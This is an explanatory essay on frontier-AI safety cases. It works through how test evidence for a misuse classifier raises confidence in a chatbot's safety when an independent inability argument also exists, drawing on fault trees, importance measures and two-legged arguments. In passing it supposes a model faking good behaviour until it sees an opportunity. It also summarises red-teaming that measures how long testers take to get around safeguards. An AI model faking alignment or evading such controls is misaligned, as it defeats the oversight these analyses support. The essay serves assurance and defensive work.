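# How evidence for one safeguard bears on a safety case with several independent argument routes

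## Safety cases, safeguards and argument routes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment, and since 2024 researchers and AI companies have been adapting them to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A developer often has several reasons for thinking a model safe, and one can be wrong while the others still hold. This makes it hard to judge how far evidence about one reason should change confidence in the whole case.

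Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot and worries that someone will use it to make a biological weapon. It adds a classifier, a second model that checks each request and blocks the dangerous ones, and the classifier passes a demanding new round of tests. The company also argues that the chatbot has too little knowledge about weapons to give dangerous help, even without the classifier. If that argument is right, the test results hardly matter, but if it's wrong, they matter a great deal. An outsider doesn't know which is the case, so how much the results should raise their confidence that the release is safe depends on how believable the argument is, and on some other things the tests leave open.

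### Where safety cases came from

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, evidence, arguments and scope. The objectives state what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. In the paper's sketch for a frontier model, the yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The evidence includes test results and reports from red teams (testers who play the attacker). The arguments explain why that evidence is enough to show that the system meets the objectives. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the model and which protective measures are running. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Following a standard or running the best available tests helps the developer's case only if the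 developer can also explain why that makes the system safe.

This insistence on outcomes was a reaction to an older practice in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance meant following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that following rules made companies think through the safety of a whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965; defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicles followed later. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. They also report that critics say the documents give a false sense of assurance and are very hard to write well or to review.

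Work on safety cases for AI began in earnest with *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which catalogued the arguments a developer could make. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", admitting that its own documents don't yet meet the standard. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

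Some specialists in safety assurance have criticized the result. Feakins and colleagues grant that the AI work tests models rigorously and has been very influential, but they think it adopted the name without much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI researchers start the safety case too late. Engineers in established industries start it when they start the design, and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly started from a finished model and argued that it is safe to release because testers did not catch it doing anything dangerous. An aircraft maker who reasoned this way would reassure passengers by pointing out that the test planes hadn't crashed, rather than by explaining the design decisions that made crashes unlikely. Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could end up as "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision. They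 also find mistakes in how the cases are constructed. One published template, for example, goes straight from evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without arguing why the evidence supports that claim.

The complaint about timing is somewhat weaker now that OpenAI's guidelines cover training as well as release, though guidelines are much less than a completed safety case. The missing argument bears directly on the problem of the classifier, because a developer has to write down what else must be true for a test result to support a claim. Without those written assumptions, reviewers have nothing to examine when they judge how strongly the result supports the claim.

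### What developers argue

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments by what is supposed to keep the model from causing a catastrophe.

An inability argument claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The developer's red team lists strategies that users or the model itself might use to cause the harm, and designs proxy tasks that anyone able to carry out those strategies could also do. The developer then trains the model specifically on these tasks and shows that it still fails. The argument works only if the training brings out whatever ability the model has, the model stays incapable while it is in use, and the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues think the last condition could be hard to justify, because users can combine a model with other software in more ways than any red team will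 try.

A control argument claims that the measures around a model stop harm, even if the model would be harmful when unrestricted. These measures, called safeguards, prevent or detect harm. Examples are a classifier that blocks requests and a monitor that flags suspicious actions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the broader term "frontier mitigations", which includes access controls, attempts to train good behaviour into the model, and limits on the model's capabilities. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data, for example, is a protective measure, but it strengthens the inability argument rather than the control argument.

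A trustworthiness argument is that the model won't do harm even if it could, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. The developer has to show that good behaviour in testing will continue in use. It may not if real use differs from the tests, if a rare input triggers a catastrophic failure, or if the model is faking good behaviour until it sees an opportunity. For much more powerful AI systems, Clymer and colleagues add deference arguments, in which people rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

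They expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as capabilities grow. If they are right, the claim that makes the classifier look unnecessary will be the first to stop holding, so the same classifier with the same test results will probably deserve more credit on next year's model than on this year's.

### Premises that need each other and routes that don't

The premises of a single argument usually support its conclusion only when taken together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published inability argument about cyberattacks as an example. The argument's top claim, that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, splits into the claims that the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. These are two halves of one argument, not separate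 arguments for the same conclusion, because a model that is useless for conventional attacks but invents new kinds of attack isn't safe.

When an argument needs all its premises to hold, an assessor must be surer of each premise than of the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues calculated that, for a fragment of that argument with only seven components, an assessor who wants to be 95% sure of the whole must be about 99.3% sure of each component (0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is roughly 0.95). They suspect that assessors would struggle to be that sure, especially about components that involve judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has far more than seven components. They caution that the calculation assumes the claims are independent and must all hold, and that the requirement might be less demanding where several different sub-arguments support one claim.

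The chatbot example concerns that other structure. A route is a set of premises that together suffice for the safety conclusion. (The engineering literature calls a route a leg, and an argument with two routes a two-legged argument.) An extra route can still support the conclusion if another fails, whereas an extra premise within a route is one more thing the assessor could be wrong about.

A safeguard rarely makes up a route by itself. The route also depends on auxiliary assumptions, which are premises that must hold for a test result or a safeguard to support the conclusion people draw from it. For the classifier, one such assumption is that all traffic passes through it, because it can't block requests it never receives. Another is that the company deployed the version it tested. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability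 claims*, give an example from protection-system software of the kind used in nuclear plants. Engineers feed the software thousands of simulated demands and count the failures, and the count is evidence about real operation only if the simulated demands resemble the real ones.

### Two barriers or two reasons

Redundancy can be a property of a system or of an argument, and the two are easy to confuse. A system has redundancy when a second barrier can stop a harm that gets past the first. OpenAI describes its defences as layers that reduce dependence on any single safeguard, so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit the harm. Redundancy in an argument means that people have a second reason to believe its conclusion. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that the two kinds are closely similar, and they use the mathematics of redundant systems as a starting point for analysing redundant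 arguments.

The number of safeguards in a safety case can differ from the number of reasons to trust them. If a red team has attacked a classifier and a separate group has analysed how it works, there are two reasons to trust one safeguard. A company that uses two classifiers but relies on a single test of both together has only one reason to trust the pair.

Multiplying two failure probabilities means something different for filters than for arguments. If two filters each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, about ten attacks in a thousand will get through both. If an assessor has two unrelated arguments for safety and gives each a one-in-ten chance of being mistaken, the same multiplication gives a one-in-a-hundred chance that both are mistaken. If they are, the number of successful attacks out of a thousand could be none or nine hundred, so the one in a hundred is not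 an attack success rate.

The chatbot has a bit of both. Either a working classifier or a model without the relevant capability would keep a would-be weapon-maker from getting help, so in a loose sense two things protect the public. But the lack of capability does not stop some fixed share of attacks. The model either has the capability or lacks it, and any probability an assessor assigns to this measures how sure the assessor is.

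### Confidence is not the same as risk

Confidence in a claim is the assessor's probability that the claim is true, and doubt is one minus that. Safety claims often contain a probability of their own, which is easily confused with the assessor's confidence. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, 4,603 demands without a failure allow engineers to be 99% confident that the software fails less than once in a thousand demands, provided that the assumptions behind the test hold. The 99% is how strongly the engineers should believe the claimed limit on the software's failure rate. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose forecasts of sun have come true 19 times out of 20. The track record shows how reliable the forecasting has been, which is separate from what the forecaster predicts.

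A route is sound when all its premises are true and together suffice for the conclusion. If no route is sound, the conclusion is unsupported but may still be true by luck, perhaps because nobody capable of following the chatbot's instructions wants a weapon. Bloomfield and Littlewood conservatively count a claim as false whenever all the assumptions behind it are false. This is a sensible precaution for a safety engineer, as long as nobody treats the resulting doubt as a measured probability of failure.

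A safety case's conclusion can be false without harm following. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, the objective is a yearly probability of mass death below one in ten million. If that claim is false, the true probability might be one in a million or one in a hundred, so an assessor who gives the claim a 10% chance of being false is not predicting a 10% chance of catastrophe. But 90% confidence can still leave a large risk. A 10% chance that the yearly risk is one in a hundred amounts to a risk of one in a thousand a year, which is ten thousand times the limit.

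### A running example

To put numbers on the chatbot example, let C be the safety conclusion that releasing the chatbot to the public does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. Route A has one premise, that the model lacks the capability. (A real inability argument would need all the premises described above, which this example combines into one.) Route B has two premises: S, that the classifier works, and K, that its auxiliary assumptions hold. Either route is sufficient for C, but route B needs both S and K.

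| Premise | Meaning | Confidence before the new tests | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model lacks the capability | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| S | The classifier works | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| K | The classifier's auxiliary assumptions hold | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real model or classifier. The example also assumes that the tests change only the assessor's view of S, which may well not be true of real tests.

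In reliability engineering terms, the premises form two path sets, meaning sets whose truth suffices for C: A alone, and S with K. They also form two cut sets, meaning sets whose joint failure defeats every route: A with S, and A with K. Better evidence for S makes the joint failure of A and S less likely, but not that of A and K, in which the model is capable and the dangerous requests bypass a working classifier.

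Credit is the rise in confidence in C that the evidence for the classifier warrants. Confidence in S has risen by 0.35, but the table isn't enough to determine how much confidence in C should rise as a result. An assessor also needs to know how likely the premises are to fail together, and how confident to be in C if neither route is sound.

There are four views on how evidence for one safeguard bears on the safety case. Under the first, the safeguard's credit is the amount its evidence changes confidence in the conclusion. Under the second, associated with a method called Assurance 2.0, each route must be sound by itself before anyone combines them. Under the third, each layer of protection gets a fixed, capped credit if it passes a test of independence. Under the fourth, the credit is divided between the safeguard and its auxiliary assumptions. The choice among them depends largely on three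 disputed questions: whether support for a premise also supports the conclusion, whether the routes are independent, and whether the arguments AI companies actually make, such as those in Anthropic's risk reports, would still hold if a safeguard were lost.

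## Crediting a safeguard by how much it changes the conclusion

To decide whether to release the chatbot, the company needs to know whether C is true, so the classifier's quality matters only as far as it bears on C. Reliability engineers reason this way about machine parts, as do Bayesian assessors, who revise their confidence as evidence comes in. Bayesian assessors credit the new test results by how much they change confidence in C, and give no credit to even excellent results if that confidence stays the same.

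The best argument for this view is that it puts very different kinds of work on one scale. Suppose the company has a month left before release. It could test the classifier again, check that no traffic bypasses it, or search harder for hidden knowledge of weapons. The company has no obvious way to compare the quality of a red-team exercise with that of a network audit, but each would change confidence in C by some amount, and it can compare those amounts. The method needs no special rules for backup routes or auxiliary assumptions, because both are already in the calculation, and it handles bad results the same way as good ones. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that assessors must quantify their confidence in the claim to assess risk properly.

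The chatbot's two routes have real counterparts in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes both an inability case and a control case for misuse. The paper treats protective measures as necessary once the model has dangerous capabilities, so a developer might move from the inability case to the control case. An assessor who isn't sure whether the model has reached that point has to weigh both cases at once.

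### Listing the routes and the ways they fail

The calculation starts from the path sets and cut sets, which engineers find by fault tree analysis. They pick an unwanted event, such as a loss of cooling, and trace which combinations of basic events, called cut sets, would cause it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls a cut set minimal if all its events are needed to cause the unwanted event. In a safety case, each basic event is a premise being false, and the unwanted event is the failure of every argument route.

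Each path set contains the premises that one route needs. To find the minimal cut sets, an assessor lists every combination that takes one premise from each route, then removes any set that contains a smaller one. For the chatbot, this gives {A, S} and {A, K}. Suppose the company adds a monitor, M, that sees only the traffic that reaches the classifier, so it also needs K. The routes are now {A}, {S, K} and {M, K}, and the combinations are {A, S, M}, {A, S, K}, {A, K, M} and {A, K}. The second and third contain {A, K}, so the minimal cut sets are {A, S, M} and {A, K}. The monitor therefore gives some protection against a broken classifier but none against traffic that bypasses them both.

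Deleting a safeguard means removing every route that uses it and recomputing confidence in C. Without the classifier, only route A remains, so confidence in C is P(A), or 0.8.

An assessor can do the calculation using either successes or failures. NASA does both for a two-valve system and gets a failure probability of about 8 in 10,000 each time, but counting failures takes less work. The chatbot's safety case is also easier to assess by adding up doubts.

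### Solving the running example

Two simplifications make the example solvable. The premises are independent, so the assessor learns nothing about the others from finding that one is false. The assessor also counts C as false if no route is sound.

Route B is sound with probability P(S)P(K), because it needs both premises, so it fails with probability 1 − P(S)P(K). Route A fails with probability 1 − P(A). C loses all its support only if both fail, and independence allows the assessor to multiply:

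P(C) = 1 − (1 − P(A))(1 − P(S)P(K))

Before the tests this is 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.908. After the tests it is 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.145 = 0.971. The gain is 0.063, much less than the rise of 0.35 in confidence that the classifier works. Subtracting one formula from the other shows where the rest went:

gain = (1 − P(A)) × P(K) × rise in P(S) = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.063

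The 0.2 is the probability that the model has the capability. The test results can matter only in that case, because if the model lacks the capability, C is true whatever the classifier does. The 0.9 is the probability that a working classifier protects anyone, and the 0.35 is how much the tests changed the probability that the classifier works. If the assessor were 99% sure that the model lacked the capability, the same tests would change the probability of C by only 0.003. With no inability argument, they would change it by 0.315.

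Deleting the classifier from theAI system's safety case shows its whole contribution, which differs from the credit due to the tests. Before the tests, the classifier raised confidence in C from 0.8 to 0.908, a contribution of 0.108. After the tests, it contributes 0.171. The credit due to the tests is the difference between these contributions, which is again 0.063.

The cut sets show what doubt remains. Before the tests, the probability that A and S both fail was 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the probability that A and K both fail was 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. (These add up to 0.1 rather than 0.092 because the sum double-counts the 0.008 chance that all three fail.) The tests reduce the first probability to 0.01 and leave the second at 0.02. Most of the remaining doubt therefore involves the classifier's auxiliary assumptions, and even a perfect classifier could not raise confidence in C above 0.98.

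Bad results lower confidence in C by the same calculation. If the testers had broken the classifier often enough to lower confidence in S to 0.2, confidence in C would have fallen by 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.072, to 0.836.

Counting C as false when no route is sound makes these effects as large as possible. An assessor who thinks C would still have an even chance of being true in that case should halve them, and credit the good results with about 0.032.

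### Absolute and proportional gains

The tests cut doubt about C from 0.092 to 0.029, a reduction of about 68%. Unlike the gain of 0.063, this percentage doesn't depend on route A. Doubt is 0.2 × 0.46 before the tests and 0.2 × 0.145 after them, so route A's factor of 0.2 cancels when one is divided by the other.

| Confidence that the model lacks the capability | Doubt about C before | Doubt about C after | Absolute gain | Proportional cut |
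|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.368 | 0.116 | 0.252 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 0.092 | 0.029 | 0.063 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.0046 | 0.00145 | 0.003 | 68% |

Decisions about release or spending should use the absolute gain, because the harm at stake is the same size whichever row the company is in. A month of testing is probably worth it if it removes 0.252 of doubt, but may well not be if it removes 0.003. The proportional cut is more useful to someone who knows the classifier but not the model, such as an outside laboratory whose client will attach the same classifier to several chatbots. The laboratory can report that its results cut any existing doubt by two thirds, and each assessor can apply that to their own figure. It must also state its view of K, because the same results would cut doubt by 25% if there were only an even chance that the auxiliary assumptions held.

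A proportional figure is also easy to abuse, since "we cut doubt by two thirds" sounds equally impressive in every row of the table. Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised that decisions are best based on overall measures, such as how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged. It accepted relative measures where the effect on the whole plant is hard to calculate.

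### Four measures of importance

Engineers have several measures of how much a system depends on one part, and an assessor can apply them to the classifier. Let q be the probability that the classifier doesn't work, which is 0.4 before the tests and 0.05 after them. Doubt about C is then a straight line:

doubt = 0.18q + 0.02

The 0.02 is the doubt that would remain with a perfect classifier. Doubt would be 0.2 if the classifier were certain to fail. In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä write the risk of a nuclear plant in the same form, and all four measures can be derived from that form.

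| Measure | Definition | Before the tests | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Doubt if the classifier certainly fails, minus doubt if it certainly works | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | Share of present doubt that a perfect classifier would remove | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Risk achievement worth | Doubt if the classifier certainly fails, divided by present doubt | 2.2 | 6.9 |
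| Risk reduction worth | Present doubt, divided by doubt if the classifier certainly works | 4.6 | 1.45 |

Birnbaum importance, which Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the slope of the line. It doesn't change with confidence in S, because it depends only on the rest of the argument. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, remark that some may see this as a weakness, since a part that almost never fails can have the same Birnbaum importance as one that fails constantly. But it is convenient for crediting evidence, because the credit for any test result that changes only S is 0.18 times the change in confidence in S.

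After the tests, the other measures seem to contradict each other. Risk achievement worth has tripled, which suggests that the classifier matters more, while Fussell-Vesely importance has fallen by more than half, which suggests that it matters less. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) introduced the two kinds of measure for different purposes, risk achievement worth to find the features that most need upkeep and risk reduction worth to find those most worth improving.

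Both readings are right about the chatbot. Doubt about C is now only 0.029, largely because the assessor trusts the classifier. If the classifier broke, doubt would return to 0.2, about seven times its present level, so the case depends on the classifier more than before. But even perfecting it would remove only 0.009 of the 0.029. The company should therefore retest the classifier after every update, to check that it hasn't got worse, and spend its improvement budget on the auxiliary assumptions. The Fussell-Vesely importance of K has risen from 0.13 to 0.66.

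Laitonen and Niemelä think engineers would do better without this pair of measures. Anyone who knows q and the Fussell-Vesely importance can work out the risk achievement worth, so reporting it adds no information. Relative measures can also change when the part they describe hasn't. In their example, a single line with a pump, a valve and a pipe fails about once in a hundred demands. Adding a second pump and valve reduces this to about two in 100,000. The pipe hasn't changed, but its risk achievement worth rises from about 99 to about 47,000, because hardly anything else can now make the system fail. A manager who looked only at that figure might think the upgrade had created a problem with the pipe. Laitonen and Niemelä recommend plotting Birnbaum importance against the part's own failure probability, so that a part moves on the chart only if the part itself or the system's protection against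 its failure has changed.

Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024) point out in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* that the name "Fussell-Vesely" covers two different calculations. The stricter definition divides the combined probability of all cut sets that contain the part by the total. For the classifier, this gives 0.87 before the tests and 0.34 after them. These figures are higher than the values in the table because they include the cases where A, S and K all fail. A perfect classifier wouldn't help in those cases, since the traffic might never reach it. Bäckström and colleagues prefer the version in the table, which they call fractional contribution, because it equals the share of risk that a perfect part would remove.

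A more serious difficulty with this approach is that parts can look insignificant one at a time but matter a great deal together, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned. Suppose the company runs two classifiers that each work with probability 0.95, fail independently and share the same auxiliary assumptions. Deleting either one lowers confidence in C by less than 0.01, but deleting both lowers it by 0.18. A manager who removed every safeguard that made little difference on its own would therefore remove both. An assessor can avoid this mistake by testing the deletion of groups as well as single safeguards, though the number of possible groups soon becomes large.

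### What a second argument adds

The running example treats a sound route as a guarantee, but a system can always pass its tests by luck. Bloomfield and Littlewood allow for this in an analysis they first presented as *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003). By then British engineers had already used a two-legged argument for the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, but nobody had a formal theory of how much a second leg strengthened the case.

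Suppose p is the probability that the assumptions behind a testing-based leg are false, and α is the doubt that remains even if they are true. Total doubt is then at most α(1 − p) + p. If both are 0.1, this comes to 0.19, so the leg supports 81% confidence. More testing would lower α but not p, so it could never raise that confidence above 90%.

A second testing leg with the same figures helps only if its assumptions can hold when those of the first leg don't. Let r be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two valid legs are worth no more than one, which makes total doubt at most α(1 − r) + r. If r is 0.05, confidence rises from 81% to 85.5%. If r is 0.01, the value that independence would give, it rises to 89.1%. But if r is 0.1, the two sets of assumptions always fail together, and the second leg adds nothing. Engineers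 might try to do better than independence by designing each leg to avoid the other's weaknesses. Halving r to 0.005 would bring confidence to only 89.55%, though, because the cautious assumption imposes a ceiling of 90%. (The paper derives its formula from the condition that the two sets of assumptions are never both true, which doesn't fit these numbers. The cautious assumption is enough to give the same formula, so the results stand.)

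That caution makes a large difference. If two valid testing legs made the claim certain, independent assumptions would give 97.2% confidence instead of 89.1%, though Bloomfield and Littlewood think this may be too optimistic. Multiplying the two legs' doubts, as in the chatbot formula, would give 96.4%. To use that formula for two routes that both rely on testing, an assessor has to argue that a lucky run in one set of tests doesn't make a lucky run in the other more likely.

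Mixing two kinds of argument works better. Suppose mathematicians prove that a program matches its specification. If the specification captures what the engineers need, the software has no faults of the relevant kind. With 90% confidence in the specification, the proof leg has a doubt of 0.1. Combining it with the testing leg, whose doubt is 0.19, gives a joint doubt of 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019, or 98.1% confidence, if the assumptions are independent. Multiplying is justified here because a valid proof leaves no doubt, even if the software passed its tests by luck.

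The same pair is fragile when the tests go badly. A single failure in testing shows that the software has a fault, which refutes the proof leg and leaves only the testing leg. That may be enough, since Bloomfield and Littlewood note that one failure alongside 6,635 successful demands still supports, with 99% confidence, the claim that the software fails less than once in a thousand demands. The chatbot has a similar weakness. If testers get past the classifier and obtain accurate instructions, they have also shown that the model has the capability. If confidence in S fell to 0.2 and confidence in A to 0.1, confidence in C would be 0.26, far below the 0.8 that seemed to be the minimum when only the classifier was in question.

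Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that real assumptions are ever fully independent, and they call their theory tentative. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (2007), Littlewood and Wright later used a Bayesian network, a diagram of how beliefs depend on one another, to study an idealized two-legged argument.

### An AI example with and without safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) makes the same kind of comparison for an AI assistant, but calculates risk rather than confidence. Its hypothetical developer has already found that the assistant, without safeguards, would give real help to a novice who wanted to cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore cannot make an inability argument, which corresponds to setting P(A) to zero in the chatbot formula.

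The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. Experts write requests that represent what a novice attacker would need, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. For each tester, the developer records how many requests the assistant answered and how long the tester spent getting around the safeguards. A separate exercise estimates how much time account bans would add.

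What the developer calls an uplift model then turns time into annual risk. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year (a), how much damage a success would do (D), how likely a person is to keep trying for a given time (f), and the chance of success after that time (p). The risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates it for a world without the assistant, one with the unprotected assistant and one with the protected assistant. In the model, the only effect of safeguards is to slow attackers down. Suppose an attacker can use five answers a day, and getting around the safeguards adds a day per answer. Fifty answers then take sixty days instead of ten. Someone who gives up after sixty days with the protected assistant has the same chance of success as someone who used the unprotected one for ten.

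The safeguards' contribution is the risk without them minus the risk with them, the same comparison we made by deleting the chatbot's classifier. To decide on release, the developer instead takes the risk with the protected assistant, subtracts the risk in a world without the assistant, and releases it only if the difference is below a threshold. A safeguard could therefore earn a lot of credit for removing most of the danger and still leave too much risk for release. Because the red team faces nearly all the safeguards at once, its results show their combined effect but not how much the classifiers contribute by themselves.

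Clymer and colleagues also simulate safeguards that work until a chosen date after release and then fail completely. Attackers who are partway through an attempt continue with an unprotected assistant. In the example run, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so the developer's promise to correct problems within one month would be fast enough. This depends on the harm being slow to bring about, and one month could be too long if an attacker needed only a few days.

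All of this assumes that the requests are representative, that the testers are at least as capable as real novices, and that the assistant behaves the same way in testing as in use. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none.

### If the inputs are guesses

Nobody has measured the 0.8, the 0.6 or the 0.9 in the chatbot example, and a real assessor would have little more to base such numbers on. The formula may therefore only make guesses look precise. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, acknowledge that experts struggle to give consistent and accurate confidence levels, and that software will combine rough estimates into a figure with seven decimal places. They treat the numbers as starting points. An analyst changes them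 and checks how much the conclusion changes, paying more attention to ratios than to absolute values.

In one of their examples, an algorithm has two independent pieces of support. The engineers are 90% confident in their test results but think that even correct results give only 17% support to the claim that the algorithm is correct. They are 50% confident in a formal proof, which would establish the claim if valid. Combining these in the same way as the chatbot's routes gives about 58% confidence in the claim. Becoming certain of the test results would raise this by less than one percentage point, while raising confidence in the proof to 90% would bring it to about 92%. The engineers should therefore get the proof checked, and this would still be the right choice if their estimates were quite far off.

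Haugen and Rausand recommend that analysts start with rough estimates, calculate the Birnbaum importance of each part, and then spend most of their time getting better data on the parts where it is high.

Suppose the chatbot's assessor can say only that confidence in A is between 0.6 and 0.95, and confidence in K is between 0.7 and 0.98. The credit for the tests then ranges from about 0.01 to 0.14. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about A, so the company would learn more about the value of its classifier tests by investigating the model's capabilities than by auditing its traffic.

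The release decision may be less sensitive to confidence in A than the credit is. Suppose the company will release the chatbot only if confidence in C is at least 0.95, and K stays at 0.9. Before the tests, it needed confidence of at least 0.89 in A. With the new results, about 0.66 is enough. The tests therefore change the decision only if confidence in A is between about 0.66 and 0.89. An assessor who can't choose between 0.75 and 0.85 doesn't have to, because the tests change the decision at either value.

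Varying the inputs can't correct a wrong list of routes, however. Hobbs and colleagues began their work after engineers discovered that a piece of test equipment used for an already issued safety case had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on results in many branches of the argument, and the usual tree diagram couldn't show the connection. They propose recording who produced and approved each piece of evidence, and with what equipment. When they tried this on a safety case for a train control system, with 42 pieces of evidence, their program flagged that one approver had signed off a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut confidence in the top-level claim by 68%. An analyst who varied the confidence in each report separately would have missed this effect.

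## Requiring each route to be sound before combining them

The chatbot formula works with any numbers, so an assessor could enter 0.9 for K without checking whether traffic bypasses the classifier and still get a fairly high confidence in C. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases, guards against this by requiring assessors to check that the argument is logically sound and search for reasons it might fail before they calculate confidence. If the argument fails either check, they don't calculate it. John Rushby developed the method with Robin Bloomfield, who had earlier worked with Littlewood on two-legged arguments.

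### Soundness and doubts come first

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats a safety case as an informal proof. Evidence supports claims, and those claims support broader ones, up to the safety conclusion. At each step, the subclaims must together guarantee their parent claim. If they only make it likely, the argument has a gap that could hide a safety flaw. Developers fill such gaps with a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step works. For instance, a developer who argues that a system is safe because it handles every known hazard needs the side-claim that the list of known hazards is complete. K plays much the same role for the chatbot.

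Soundness requires true premises, but nobody can be certain of premises about the real world, so Bloomfield and Rushby ask for "indefeasible" belief in them. Belief is indefeasible when the developers have dealt with every credible doubt so thoroughly that they expect no new information to change the decision.

The developers must also show that their evidence separates true claims from false ones. High confidence after a test doesn't establish this. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), assessors are 99.5% confident that some software is correct after it passes its tests, but they were already about 98.5% confident beforehand, and a faulty program would have passed a third of the time. The chatbot tests are much better at this. To raise confidence in S from 0.6 to 0.95, their results must be nearly 13 times as likely if the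 classifier works as if it doesn't.

The next step is to look for defeaters, which are reasons why part of the argument might fail. Barrett and colleagues describe three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a user getting weapon instructions past the classifier. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as testers having marked some of the chatbot's answers wrongly. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, if all the test requests were in English, good results might be weak evidence of how the safeguard handles requests in other languages.

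Until the developers refute a defeater, the claim it targets is unsupported, and so is every claim above it, including the safety conclusion. They can refute it, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt if they show the risk is small enough. Small doubts can add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to count them. For example, ten minor warnings from a program that checks software might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

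### Why the second route isn't a spare

Bloomfield and Rushby require both routes in a two-route argument to be sound, whereas many engineers would let a reviewer who rejects one route use the other. In their example, a developer wants to show that some software contains no unreachable code, leftover code that should never run but could cause trouble if a fault activated it. Testing falls slightly short of the planned coverage, so the developer adds static analysis, which examines the program without running it. They accept the conclusion only if the subclaims about testing and static analysis are both sound.

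They calculate confidence differently. They imagine all the scenarios in which the software might contain unreachable code, which they call concerns, and give each a probability. Testing eliminates some concerns, static analysis eliminates others, and both eliminate some of the same ones. Confidence in the conclusion depends on the total probability of the concerns that at least one method has eliminated. A second subclaim can therefore raise confidence, even though in the logical check it is one more thing that has to be true.

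This looks inconsistent, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it departs from the usual way of combining logic and probability. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in the testing subclaim and 90% confident in the static analysis subclaim, and the two are independent. The probability that both are true is 85.5%, which measures confidence that the whole argument is right as written, while the probability that at least one is true is 99.5%, which measures confidence that enough of the argument is right to support the conclusion.

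The strict logical rule makes more sense as a rule about investigation. Bloomfield and Rushby think that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works and why it is safe. If one subclaim turns out to be false, the developers have misunderstood something, and they should find out what before they rely on the other subclaim.

### Choosing a rule for the numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in all the subclaims or, more cautiously, add up the doubts. Both calculations treat every subclaim as necessary, so adding a second line of support could only lower the overall confidence. They now recommend these calculations only in special cases, and choose a rule based on how the subclaims are related. The table applies their main rules to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

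| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent support for the same claim | Multiply the doubts and subtract the result from 1 | 0.997 |
| The strongest covers everything the others cover | Take the highest confidence | 0.9 |
| Each covers a separate share of the concerns | Average them, weighted by share (here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) | 0.865 |
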